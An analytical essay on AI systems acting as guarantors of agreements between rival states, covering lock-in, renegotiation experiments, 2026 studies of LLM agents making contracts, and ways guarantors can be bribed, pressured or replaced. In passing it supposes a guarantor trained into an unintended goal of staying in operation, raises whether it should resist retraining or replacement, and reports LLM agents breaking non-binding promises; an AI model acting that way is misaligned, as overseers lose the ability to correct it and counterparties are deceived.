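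An AI guarantor could close the usual ways out of an agreement. Its operators could keep it running indefinitely by moving it to new hardware, and it could detect each breach and collect a forfeit too large for anyone to pay willingly. These qualities would make it valuable to rivals, but they would also make a mistake in the terms much harder to escape.

Suppose that a helpful agreement has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming harmful to everyone bound by it. The chance that this has happened is 18 per cent after ten years, 64 per cent after fifty and 87 per cent after a hundred. If the enforcer has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing in any year, as an ordinary one might, the harmful terms will last another 20 years or so on average, but if it never lapses and never grants a release, they will last as long as there is anyone to bind. This is called lock-in, where terms stay in force although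 the people bound by them would change them if they could.

A ban on changes need not last that long to provide most of its benefits. It has to cover the flood-wall contract only from the end of the work until the next flood, and the sharecropper's contract only from the weeding until the harvest. Extending the ban further adds nothing to the incentive and increases the risk of being stuck with harmful terms.

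Permanence matters more in a settlement like the one in *Freeing Thucydides*, where rivals give up their armies because nobody will be able to reopen their dispute by force. If the settlement ended on a known date, each side might start preparing for what came after. This risk is a strong reason to refuse a state that wants to leave on its own. It is a reason to refuse a release that all the states request only if the prospect of such a release would tempt the stronger state to bribe or bully the weaker one into signing.

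## Experiments on agreements that can be revised

The case for refusing a joint release rests largely on the prediction that people who expect to be forgiven will cheat. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by letting some groups renegotiate and preventing others from doing so, and their results only partly support the prediction.

### Talking after someone has cheated

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had 346 students at an American university play a pricing game in pairs. Each player acted as a seller and chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both chose the high price in the first period, each earned 60 points. A player who broke an agreement to do so by choosing the medium price earned 114, and the partner lost 24.

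In the second period, both players did best by choosing the high price, which earned them 120 points each. If both chose the low price, each earned only 30. Only the threat of a low price in the second period was a strong enough punishment to keep both at the high price in the first. Two honest players ended with 180 points each. A cheat ended with 144 if the partner carried out the threat and 234 if the partner forgave everything. But punishing took as many points from the victim as from the cheat, so in theory players who could talk after a breach should forgive it, which would make cheating profitable.

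The students played 20 rounds, with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten, and by the tenth round 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period and 4 per cent chose the high one. After that, one group could chat freely before the first period. Another could also chat between the periods, after seeing whether the partner had cheated.

The second conversation increased cooperation, although it should have destroyed it. In the group with one conversation, use of the high price fell sharply until the 17th round, then recovered to 72 per cent by the last round. In the group with two conversations, use of the high price was higher overall and never declined.

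The theory was right about the punishments, though. When only one partner had cheated, 65 per cent of victims who could talk again then chose the high price, compared with 45 per cent of those who could not. In the last five rounds, the figures were 75 and 39 per cent. Players who knew they could talk later threatened a low price in under 2 per cent of their opening conversations, compared with 14 per cent in the other group. Most players kept their word, even though cheating gained them an average of 35 points in the 15th and 16th rounds.

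Cooper and Kühn think they did so to avoid being rebuked. Of the players whose partner had cheated them, 73 per cent used the second conversation to complain, often abusively. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". The evidence that rebukes deterred anyone is indirect. In the group with two conversations, 56 of the 76 players never received a rebuke, and they broke only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 per cent, and 52 per cent after being rebuked. So rebukes did not reform the cheats, and if they worked, they deterred people who never received one. These figures also exaggerate the difference between the two types of player, because a player who cheated would usually be rebuked and so count among the 20.

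Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, reported a contrasting result from an experiment with two versions of a two-stage game. Players could send messages only before the game in one version, and also between the stages in the other. Early messages raised cooperation in the first version but had a significantly smaller effect in the second, as the theory predicts.

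Cooper and Kühn suggest that the results differ because Andersson and Wengström's players could choose only from a limited set of messages and so could not express anger. When Cooper and Kühn ran a version of their own game with fixed messages, allowing a second exchange made little difference. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because when players exchanged fixed messages only before the first period, use of the high price fell to 12 per cent by the last round, which left little cooperation for renegotiation to undermine.

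The fixed messages also produced weak threats. They let players state what should happen if somebody cheated, and 24 per cent of pairs used them to threaten a punishment. In 90 per cent of those threats, the punishment was the medium price, which would have left a cheat with 204 points, more than the 180 for honesty. In free conversation, the punishment in every explicit threat was the low price. If an AI guarantor gave the parties a standard form with a box for the penalty, they might likewise enter one that was too small.

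How much of this applies to North and South depends on how they would ask for a waiver. Government officials who have to face each other may be ashamed to ask, while two AI systems that exchange signed requests are closer to the players with fixed messages. Cooper and Kühn doubt that reproach would work as well even between companies, where people decide in groups and may care more about colleagues than about another firm. Some may also see lying as part of business, as it is in poker.

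Neither experiment had a guarantor. Victims who wanted to punish had to do it themselves and bear the cost, so forgiving was easier. If a guarantor takes the deposit automatically, the victim has to act to forgive. That might make forgiveness rarer, but these experiments cannot show whether it would.

### Contracts that theory says are useless

Some contracts that the parties remain free to change also work better than theory predicts. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants in which one party could make an investment that directly benefited the other. Some pairs had an option contract, which gives one side the right, but not the duty, to trade on agreed terms, while others had no contract. Standard theory predicts that such a contract does not affect investment if the parties can renegotiate it.

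Suppose a boatyard has built a rescue boat that only South can use. The boat is worth 10 to South as it stands, and 16 if the yard spends 4 on fitting it for shallow water. With no contract, the two split the value equally, so the yard gets 5 for the plain boat and 8 for the fitted one. The yard won't spend 4 to gain 3, although the fitting would add 6 to the boat's value.

If South has an option to buy the boat at 12 and nobody can change the terms, South will buy only if the boat is fitted. The yard then ends with 8 if it pays for the fitting and with nothing if it doesn't. But if the parties can renegotiate, South can let the option lapse and bargain for the fitted boat at 8. No other option price solves the problem, because South never pays more than it would by bargaining. The yard can therefore never gain more than 3 from an investment of 4.

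Hoppe and Schmitz found that option contracts still increased investment significantly. They suggest that this may reflect an idea of the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, that a contract serves as a reference point for what each party feels entitled to. A yard that has agreed on 12 will see an offer of 8 as an insult and may refuse it, even at a loss. If South expects that reaction, it has a reason to honour the original price, and the yard has a reason to do the work.

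The same attachment to agreed terms can make flexible contracts work less well. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder let buyers in a laboratory market choose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one whose price would be set later within a range. The rigid contract sometimes ruled out trade because the seller's costs turned out too high for the agreed price. On standard assumptions, the flexible contract was therefore better. But sellers with flexible contracts delivered poor work much more often, although doing so cost them money, and many buyers chose rigid contracts despite the lost trades. A later experiment by the same economists, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), found that the basic pattern held when the parties could renegotiate. The chance to revise a deal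 affected how people judged the outcome even when they did not use it.

A guarantor would find this kind of resentment hard to detect. If North feels that South took advantage of it in a renegotiation, it might keep its troops out of the zone as promised but stop passing on flood warnings, which the agreement never mentioned. Both signatures on the new terms would be genuine, and North would not have breached the agreement. But if people treat agreed terms as a standard of fairness, those terms keep some force even when a guarantor would release anyone who asked. Both effects depend on feelings of entitlement, and an AI system bargaining on a government's behalf may neither have nor imitate such feelings.

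### Agreements between AI agents

Two studies from 2026 tested agreements between AI agents built on language models. *CoopEval*, published in April, put six models into four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, matched it with every combination of the others, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They compared unaided play with play under one of several arrangements that might support cooperation.

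The table gives the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures in the last column come from a simulation of 1,000 steps in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best. The researchers did not calculate this figure for reputation.

| What the agents could rely on | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
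| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: the partner's past actions | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation: also the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract that sets payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

To make a contract, each AI agent proposed payments that would depend on what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, decided whether to accept the winning one, and then played the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got 3 and the victim got 0. Any payment above 1 from a lone cheat to the victim makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. About 81 per cent of the contracts the agents proposed for this game made cooperating at least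 as good as cheating, whatever the other player did.

In a two-player game those payments go to the victim, so allowing waivers should change nothing if the agents care only about points. The 0.99 for repeated play looks more vulnerable, because agents that could talk after a breach might agree to start again.

It is unclear how readily language models forgive. *CoopEval* cites earlier work that found older models more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in its own reputation games, models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous and averaged only 0.56, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 by getting more than an equal share. An agent that gives away too much when it signs a contract might also accept too little for a waiver.

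*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents more freedom over the terms of their contracts. Two copies of the same model cross a grid of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing.

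Players can promise to pay for each other's later steps. Without a contract, these promises were not binding, and the six models broke 32 per cent of them on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke about 1 per cent, and the smaller of the two Qwen models broke 94 per cent.

In other versions, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. When software turned the contract into code and made the promised payments automatically, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, up from 61 per cent without a contract.

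Contracts left in ordinary language did worse than no contract at all on those boards, and both players finished in only 46 per cent of games. A separate model read the negotiation at every turn and judged accurately whether the contract covered a step. Ordinary-language and coded contracts covered about the same number of squares, only 1.3 per player on average, so the players still needed further deals. They behaved differently under the two kinds of contract, accepting 0.7 further deals per game with ordinary-language contracts, half as many as with coded ones. When players with ordinary-language contracts explained why they had turned a deal down, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under coded contracts.

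The agents in effect treated an incomplete contract as complete. This could be a problem for any design that relies on the parties to fill gaps later. Even if an AI guarantor allowed every sensible amendment, bad terms could persist because the agents negotiating for the parties never proposed a change.

Neither study lets agents waive or rewrite an agreement in force. In *CoopEval*, the winning contract governs the game that follows, and agents cannot change it. Players in the grid game can add new promises to a contract, but they cannot cancel a duty or excuse a failure. A player can also choose not to step on a square that its partner has agreed to pay for. Wyse and colleagues list renegotiation among the topics for future work.

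The grid game would be a good place to add them, because its coded contracts contain a penalty that benefits nobody. If a player cannot supply a promised chip, it immediately scores 0 for the whole game, and its partner receives none of the lost points. If the partner could waive that penalty in return for a share of the points, both would gain, as North and South would from a waiver when a guarantor is about to destroy a deposit.

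What a victim could get for such a waiver would probably depend on who was in the stronger position. In a version where players traded points for reaching the goal, some boards let one player finish alone while the other needed help. On 39 per cent of those boards, the contract gave points to only one player. The player that could finish alone did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, coming out 7.4 points ahead on average in the contracts where it made them. If waivers followed the same pattern, a victim in the weaker position would get little in return for granting one.

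### An experiment with waivers and floods

The border zone game could provide a direct test. Two agents play North and South for many rounds. Ordinary rounds keep the earlier payoffs of 6 for a state that enters alone and −2 each if both enter. A guarantor takes a forfeit of 7 from any state that enters without a release. In some rounds a flood strikes the zone, and the agents learn of it before they act. Only North has boats, and each state gains 4 if North goes in.

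The researchers would vary whether the guarantor destroys the forfeit or gives it to the other state, and whether it refuses all releases and waivers or grants any that both agents sign. If the agents care only about points and bargain as equals, each state should average the following.

| Rule | Ordinary round | Flood round |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit destroyed, no release or waiver | 0 | 0 |
| Forfeit destroyed, release or waiver if both sign | −2 | 4 |
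| Forfeit paid to the other state, no release or waiver | 0 | 0 |
| Forfeit paid to the other state, release or waiver if both sign | 0 | 4 |

If the forfeit is destroyed, free release is worth having only if floods strike in more than a third of rounds. If the forfeit is paid to the other state, free release does no harm in ordinary rounds and helps in floods. The last row is most worth checking because it assumes that a victim never gives up money it is owed. Language models trained to be agreeable might give it up when a partner apologises or pleads.

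The most useful measurement would be the price of a waiver. With these numbers, a destroyed forfeit deters a breach only if the victim can charge more than six-sevenths of the forfeit's value for a waiver. Researchers could measure how that price changes when a stronger model bargains with a weaker one. Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with itself. Neither study used the most capable models of late 2026, which may be better at spotting a profitable waiver.

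Half of the pairs should be able to talk freely, and the other half should only be able to exchange fixed offers. For comparison, the researchers would also need human pairs to play the same game for the same stakes. If free conversation reduces cheating among people but not among AI agents, Cooper and Kühn's explanation would gain support, and governments that let AI systems negotiate their waivers would lose a restraint on cheating that human negotiators provide.

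## Whether the guarantor can be bought, pressed or replaced

A rule against release is only as reliable as whoever applies it. North and South could guard against their own leniency by requiring an outsider's consent to any waiver or rewriting. The law allows for this. Davis notes that English and American courts will enforce a contract that gives a third party a right the original parties cannot later take back. But the outsider could then consent to a release in exchange for payment.

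### What one outsider would charge

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used a house sale to show how a third party who holds a commitment can be bought off. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which seems to force the seller to accept $16,000. The seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 if it refuses. The third party gets nothing from a sale at that price, so it should take the money. Hart and Moore (1998) also discussed this kind of collusion in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Davis calls the flaw well known.

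Suppose South promises to pay a bank a forfeit of 10 if it ever changes the flood-wall builder's pay. Moving a careful builder to flat pay saves South 0.94 on average, so South would never pay 10 to do it. But the bank gets nothing while the contract stays the same. If South offers the bank 0.3 to waive the forfeit, the bank is better off and South still saves 0.64. Raising the forfeit to 1,000 would make no difference, because nobody would ever pay it.

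In the border zone, a waiver costs North less before a breach than after one. If the bank is to receive North's deposit of 10 after a breach, it can claim the full 10 once troops have crossed, and it won't sell a waiver for less. Before the crossing it has no claim. North gains 6 by crossing, so it can offer the bank 3 for a waiver signed in advance. The bank prefers 3 to nothing, North keeps the other 3, and South loses 8. South could outbid North, since it would pay up to 8 to prevent the crossing, but it would then be buying protection already promised in the agreement. The bank could also ask for another payment the next year.

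### Making consent harder to buy

Schelling suggested in a footnote that some institutions might specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A bank that guarantees 500 contracts for a yearly fee of 0.05 each earns 25 a year, and would be foolish to risk that income for a payment of 0.3. But reputation deters a sale only if clients would find out about it, and everyone involved in a secret sale has reason to keep quiet. Reputation also works better for builders' contracts than for a settlement between great powers, which could be worth more than all the fees the guarantor would ever earn.

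Secrecy can also work against corruption. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) considers an architect and a builder who both know how well each has worked, although no outsider does. Both report to a judge, which may be a computer program, and if their reports disagree, both pay a fine to a third party. Like a forfeit paid to the victim, the fine transfers money rather than destroying it, so there is no waste to avoid by renegotiating.

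The builder might lie to trigger the fine, in return for a share of what the third party collects. But the builder would have to trust the third party to pay. The third party can deny that it received a fine, and whoever enforces their secret deal cannot check, because the judge heard the reports and moved the money in private. The secret ballot gives similar protection. Schelling (1980) points out that voters who cannot prove how they voted are hard to intimidate, and their votes are hard to buy for the same reason.

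A corrupt deal is easier to enforce when it depends on something everyone can see, such as a team's output. For that case, Baliga and Sjöström let the third party report a worker who colludes with it. If output misses the target, the reported worker pays a double fine, half to the third party and half to the other worker. A worker who expects to be reported won't join the deal.

These results assume that the judge is honest, that the fines can be large and that the two main parties know all the relevant facts. Baliga and Sjöström also leave open which contract would be enforced if all three later signed a new one cancelling the old. An AI guarantor could keep its payments secret, but South could not then confirm that North had lost its deposit. Rivals who distrust each other may find that hard to accept.

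Another approach is to replace the single outsider with many claim holders. *Renegotiation Blocking Through Financial Claims* (Boukouras, 2014) describes parties who issue claims that entitle each holder to compensation if the contract changes. If the parties know that 100 claims exist, they can buy all of them for almost nothing. Each holder knows that if even one claim remains unsold, the contract won't change and every claim will be worthless, so selling at a tiny price is better than keeping the claim.

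The device works if nobody knows how many claims exist. The parties could print a large number of claims, have one party destroy a handful without counting, and give the rest to strangers in a marketplace. If each claim on the flood-wall contract pays 10, South should change the builder's pay only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that it has bought every claim. Boukouras adds that public court hearings would discourage secret changes, because nobody could sue over a broken secret deal without alerting the claim holders. Baliga and Sjöström's method needs closed hearings, so the two protections would be hard to combine.

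### The representative trustee

Davis proposes a legal version of the crowd, which he calls the representative trustee. The parties appoint a trustee for a large group, such as the members of a local business association. If the parties change their contract, whoever benefits from the change owes that benefit to the trust. The trustee cannot waive the debt, and the members cannot sell their shares in it. The entity that set up the trust dissolves afterwards, so it cannot help undo the trust. A release would therefore need the consent of every member.

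In one of Davis's examples, a web developer agrees to build a site for $100,000 and then demands $150,000. The client may have to give in, but the trustee can sue the developer for the extra $50,000. The client receives part of the proceeds, so it has a reason to tell the trustee about the demand once the site is finished and the developer can no longer threaten to stop work. A developer who foresees this has no reason to make the demand.

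Setting up the trust is cheap because the members do not have to agree to it or even know about it. Buying them out should be expensive. If reaching each member costs 0.001, contacting 5,000 of them costs 5, far more than the 0.94 that South would save. Davis also expects some members to hold out for a larger share. Boukouras's argument suggests instead that members will accept very little if they know their claims will otherwise be worthless. Members will hold out, as Davis expects, if they think a better offer will follow a refusal, but they will accept very little if the first offer is clearly the last. The ban on selling shares matters more if AI agents can contact 5,000 people at almost no cost.

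The trustee can act only against a binding change, so if North breaks the agreement and South doesn't sue, the trust has nothing to collect. An AI guarantor that takes forfeits automatically would close that gap. The trust also has some flexibility, since American courts can often alter a trust's terms when unforeseen events would defeat its purpose. But two states have no court above them, so the guarantor would probably have to hold the trust, which would then be only as reliable as the guarantor.

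### Guarantors with interests of their own

States have long asked other states to guarantee their agreements, and those guarantors usually want something for themselves. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus and the basic articles of its constitution. The constitution prohibited any amendment of those articles. If someone broke the treaty and the three guarantors could not agree on a response, each reserved the right to act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty had created.

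Greece and Turkey each had close ties to one of Cyprus's two communities. In 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out that December. The treaty prohibited union with Greece, but in July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup by supporters of union. Britain declined to intervene jointly with Turkey, so Turkey invaded alone, claiming a right to do so under the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish forces advanced again in August until they held more than a third of the island, where they remain. Turkey maintains that it acted lawfully. Both guarantors had their own reasons to want a different Cyprus, so neither had to be bribed.

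Peru and Ecuador had a better experience with their guarantors. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States guaranteed the 1942 protocol that ended the war between the two countries. The protocol left a stretch of border in the Cordillera del Cóndor unmarked, and in 1960 Ecuador declared it void. The guarantors replied that neither side could cancel it alone. They did not prevent clashes in 1981 or a short war in 1995, but they then arranged a ceasefire and sent observers. In 1998 the two presidents asked them to propose a settlement, and both congresses agreed in advance to accept it. The guarantors drew the border largely as Peru wanted and gave Ecuador a square kilometre at Tiwinza, on the Peruvian side, as private property without sovereignty.

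These guarantors also had interests of their own. Argentina secretly supplied weapons to Ecuador during the 1995 war. But none of the four claimed the disputed land, and they settled the matter through joint diplomacy, whereas each guarantor of Cyprus could claim a right to act alone. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, but they suggest that it is risky to let a guarantor with a stake in the outcome use force on its own judgement.

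### Whether an AI guarantor would keep to the rule

An AI guarantor might have no use for a bribe, but whoever pays for its computers could pressure it by threatening to stop. Leskelä imagines an arbitrator that probably has no goals beyond its job but collects the growing resources it needs from the agents it serves. If North covered four-fifths of the cost, it would have little need for a bribe because it could make this threat. The states could reduce the risk by paying for many years in advance, though an arbitrator that has to keep growing may need more than they expected.

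Training could also leave the system with goals that nobody intended, such as staying in operation. A state that discovered such a goal would know what to offer or threaten. The state might also find an argument or false evidence that reliably misled the system. Joint design is meant to prevent this kind of capture, and Forethought hopes it would make an enforcer's motives tamper-proof. Forethought is less confident about systems that each state would install to bind itself, because the other state might be unable to verify what they were really doing.

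All these risks concern whether the guarantor will apply its rule. Even if the guarantor were perfectly reliable, North and South could still find a way around it together.

### Getting round an honest guarantor

The most direct way to get around the guarantor is to retrain it, switch it off or build a successor. If two states each hold one of the two keys to its computers, they can tamper with it only by acting together. Leaving aside whether an AI system should resist everyone it serves, a guarantor that doesn't resist can protect its rule only to the extent that replacing it is slow or expensive.

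Suppose a replacement costs the two states 20 and takes six months. They won't replace the guarantor to save a deposit of 10, and if the guarantor destroys deposits within a week of a breach, the money will be gone long before the replacement is ready. But a lasting change to the border rules that is worth 4 a year to each state would pay for a new guarantor in two and a half years. The rule is therefore better at stopping the states from forgiving a single breach than at stopping a permanent change they both want.

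The states could deliberately make the guarantor harder to replace. Forethought suggests that rivals could merge functions they both perform, so that they depend on each other. If the guarantor also ran air traffic control over the border, the states would be more reluctant to switch it off. They could also give outsiders keys that are needed to replace it, but the states might then buy the outsiders' consent. Spreading an unknown number of keys among strangers, as Boukouras does with claims, would make that consent harder to buy. Each of these measures would also make it harder to remove a guarantor that turned out to be faulty.

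Side payments are an easier way round the rule, because they leave the guarantor running but undo the effect of its rulings. In the flood rounds of the experiment proposed for AI agents, a rescue is worth 4 to each state, but a ban on release and a forfeit of 7 paid to South would keep North's boats at home. If South promises to hand the 7 back, North can send the boats and both states gain 4, even though the guarantor has enforced its ban.

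North has to trust South for this to work, because South could keep the money after the rescue and North needs at least 3 of it back to break even. Neighbours who trust each other that far may not need much help from a guarantor. Others could ask a second AI guarantor to enforce the refund. Since software is easy to copy, the second could be as capable as the first. Baliga and Sjöström likewise assume that people who collude can use a judge as good as the original, and that their deal can depend on anything publicly visible. Here the refund could depend on the arrival of rescue boats, which would be easy to see.

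Side payments cannot recover a forfeit that the guarantor destroys. The rescue would still be worth 8 to the two states together. With a forfeit of 7, it could go ahead if South paid North between 3 and 4, but the states would lose 7 of that 8 and gain only 1. A forfeit of 10 would exceed the value of the rescue, so the boats would stay in harbour.

In the border zone, such deals do little harm if the forfeit goes to the victim, because the victim will not refund the forfeit for a hostile crossing unless the offender can force it to. The flood-wall contract is more vulnerable because, once the work is finished, South and the builder can leave the contract unchanged and sign a private insurance deal. If the wall holds, the builder pays South 1.76 out of its 4.48. If the wall fails, South adds 2.35 to the builder's 0.37. The builder ends up with 2.72 either way, which is the flat pay the guarantor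 was supposed to prevent, even though the guarantor has seen both sides perform the original contract as written.

Davis's trustee offers some protection against deals like this, if the original contract also covers indirect changes. If the wall holds in the flood, the builder has given up 1.76 and can report the insurance deal to the trustee, who recovers the money from South and returns part of it to the builder. If the wall fails, South can report the builder in the same way. Both sides know this before signing, which makes the deal less attractive. But the same reward would tempt South to report the 7 it had refunded for the flood rescue, and North might then not send its boats.

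## Rules between free release and no release

Some designs permit only certain changes to an agreement, and others permit any change but discourage it. In the flood-wall contract, South and the builder both gain by switching to flat pay once the work is finished, so a builder who expects the switch has no reason to take care. Attar and colleagues' contract leaves the two free to switch but adds a private coin toss that makes South unwilling to propose it.

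### How the coin toss works

Under the original terms, South pays 4.48 if the wall holds and 0.37 if it fails. This costs South 3.66 on average and leaves a careful builder with a utility of 0 after the effort. The new contract also lets the builder report offers:

1. The builder finishes the work.
2. South may propose new terms.
3. Before answering, the builder may secretly tell the guarantor that South has made an offer.
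4. If the builder does so, the guarantor tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the builder. Heads lowers the builder's utility under the old contract by 1, and tails raises it by 1.
5. The builder accepts South's offer or keeps the old contract as the toss has left it.

After heads, the old contract pays 1.65 if the wall holds and 0.14 if it fails. After tails, it pays 12.18 or 1.

Suppose South offers flat pay of 3, which both sides prefer to the original terms. A builder who accepts without reporting the offer gets a utility of 0.10. A builder who reports it first can still accept if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, the builder will keep the old contract, which is now worth 1. Reporting is worth 0.55 on average, so the builder reports. South then pays 3 half the time and an average of 9.95 the other half.

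| South's flat offer | What the builder does | South's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the original terms | 3.66 |
| Just over 1 | Reports it, and accepts only after heads | 5.47 |
| 3 | Reports it, and accepts only after heads | 6.47 |
| Just over 7.39 | Accepts whatever the coin shows | 7.39 |

Any offer that could succeed would leave South worse off than leaving the contract alone. So South makes no offer, nobody tosses a coin, and the builder has a reason to take care.

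These figures satisfy Attar and colleagues' general condition. The toss must change the builder's utility enough that it is not worth offering terms the builder would always accept, or terms the builder would accept only after heads. This must also hold if the builder was careless, in which case the original terms cost South 2.01 on average and the two kinds of offer cost at least 2.72 and 2.92. In the flood-wall contract, any change in utility above about 0.7 would be enough. The difference in cost can be small. In the paper's worked example, leaving the contract alone costs 147 and the cheapest offer that could succeed costs 149.5.

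A builder gains nothing by inventing an offer, because the toss is worth 0 on average. Attar and colleagues also describe a version that makes the result after heads slightly worse, so that a builder with no offer to report strictly prefers to stay silent.

### Why the report must stay secret

If South could see whether the builder had reported, it could offer flat pay of 2.80 on condition that the builder stayed silent. Staying silent would then be worth a guaranteed 0.03, while reporting would lead only to the toss, which is worth 0 on average. The builder would take the 2.80, and a builder who expected that would have no reason to take care.

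But if the old contract pays out, South needs proof of the report and the toss, or it could dispute the amount. Attar and colleagues' solution is to disclose both only at that point. If the builder accepts new terms instead, both stay sealed.

South might also try to rush the builder with an offer that expires at once. An earlier version of the paper, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), relied on the law of duress, which protects a party's chance to take advice before signing new terms. The later version makes the right to report part of the contract, so South cannot remove it without the builder's consent.

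The paper also shows how the parties could do without a trusted third party. The builder posts an encrypted message on a public blockchain and reveals its contents when payment is due. The coin toss is public, but the builder secretly chooses heads, tails or no bet. This version looks vulnerable, because the builder could reveal the message to South early, prove that it had placed no bet, and collect the 2.80. An AI guarantor that kept reports to itself and issued no receipts would avoid this problem.

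### When both sides want out

The toss can deter South even if South has no doubt about the builder's work. South already expects the builder to have been careful, and only the report and the toss are secret. The two cannot get rid of the toss by agreeing to delete it first, because a proposal to delete it is itself an offer, and the builder does better by reporting that offer before answering.

But the two can leave the old contract in place and add a side deal. South could promise insurance that pays only if the guarantor pays out exactly 4.48 or 0.37. A report would change those amounts and cancel the insurance, so the builder stays silent. Attar and colleagues modify the contract so that pay after a failure is the same whatever the builder reported, and South cannot use that payment to tell whether the builder reported. They say this works for a common family of preferences about risk.

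The toss is less effective between two states that care only about their average gains. It deters South in the flood-wall contract because the builder dislikes risk, so a lottery must pay more on average than a fixed payment to provide the same average utility. Suppose instead that North has crossed the border and the guarantor is about to destroy North's deposit of 10. If South reports an offer, a coin toss determines which state will owe the other 6 unless they agree on a waiver.

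North can then demand a waiver and almost 6 in cash. If South has lost the toss, it accepts, since refusing would cost it 6. If South has won, it refuses, and North loses 16. North's average loss is therefore about 5 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 it gained by crossing, so North still gains overall. The toss does help a weak South, because without it North could have made a final offer and got its waiver for almost nothing. But to deter North, the forfeit would have to exceed 12, with a larger sum staked on the toss.

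The toss also discourages good changes. If South found that a different job would now be more useful, it would take the same extra loss by proposing it. The offer with the smallest loss takes 1.81 more from South than silence does and succeeds half the time, so the change would have to be worth at least 3.6 to South.

### Expiry dates and reviews

An agreement can also limit how long its terms last. Forethought suggests that a first deal between great powers might cover only the resources they are likely to use within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if the signatories have misjudged what they will want. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be.

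A known end date can unravel an agreement that depends on the parties punishing each other. Suppose North and South have left no deposits and their agreement ends after ten rounds. Neither can be punished after round ten, so both will cross in that round. They know this in round nine, so the threat of future punishment doesn't deter them then either, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. A guarantor can prevent this by holding deposits until the last round is over, since a crossing in round ten is then penalized as heavily as any other.

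Deposits don't stop the states from preparing for the next talks. Forethought warns that both may race for the strongest position before those talks, which could wreck the original deal. Suppose that after expiry they will divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to what each has spent on arms. Each does best to spend 25, so together they spend half the prize on arms. The new terms will also favour whichever side has pulled ahead by then.

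The guarantor could instead end the agreement at a random time, so that no round is known to be the last. In the border zone, mutual punishment works if each state weights the next round at least three-quarters as heavily as the current one. Very patient states can therefore tolerate up to a one-in-four chance that the agreement will end before the next round. But random timing makes planning difficult, and the agreement might end during a crisis.

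A review without an expiry date avoids a deadline, because the old terms continue if the talks fail. This favors whoever prefers the old terms, while a fixed expiry date favors whoever would do better with no agreement.

When an agreement expires, the parties may not replace it. The New START treaty ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear forces (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but there seemed to be little agreement on a successor. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way (*Как американское «лучшее»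 стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). This is a reason not to count on renewal, but it is weaker evidence that end dates cause arms races, since the two governments had many other reasons for distrust.

If an agreement allows changes only at set times, those times have to suit the incentives it creates. In the border zone, for example, the guarantor should collect every forfeit before talks begin. Otherwise, North could cross a week before the talks and then negotiate a waiver of the forfeit.

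### Listed events, advance permission and fees

A flood can happen between scheduled reviews, so the states could allow a release whenever an event on an agreed list occurs, such as a river gauge passing five metres. The guarantor must be able to measure the event, and neither state should be able to cause or fake it. If North had more than one chance in seven of successfully faking a flood, a forfeit of 7 would no longer deter it from crossing.

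A list cannot cover events nobody foresaw, but a rule about timing would cover some of them. Under this rule, the states could sign any release before troops move but no waiver afterwards. In an ordinary round, South loses more from a crossing than North gains, so North will not offer enough to get South's permission in advance. In a flood, both states gain from a rescue, so South will sign before the boats leave. The rule assumes that South can refuse freely and there is time to ask.

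A ban on changes should begin once the party the penalty is meant to influence has acted. For the flood-wall contract, that is when the work ends.

The guarantor could also charge a fee for any release or waiver. The table compares these rules in the flood game from the proposed experiment, showing what each state gets if the two bargain as equals. The forfeit is 7 and the fee is 6.5, and the guarantor destroys both.

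| Rule | Ordinary round | Flood round |
|---|---|---|
| Any release or waiver that both sign | −2 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
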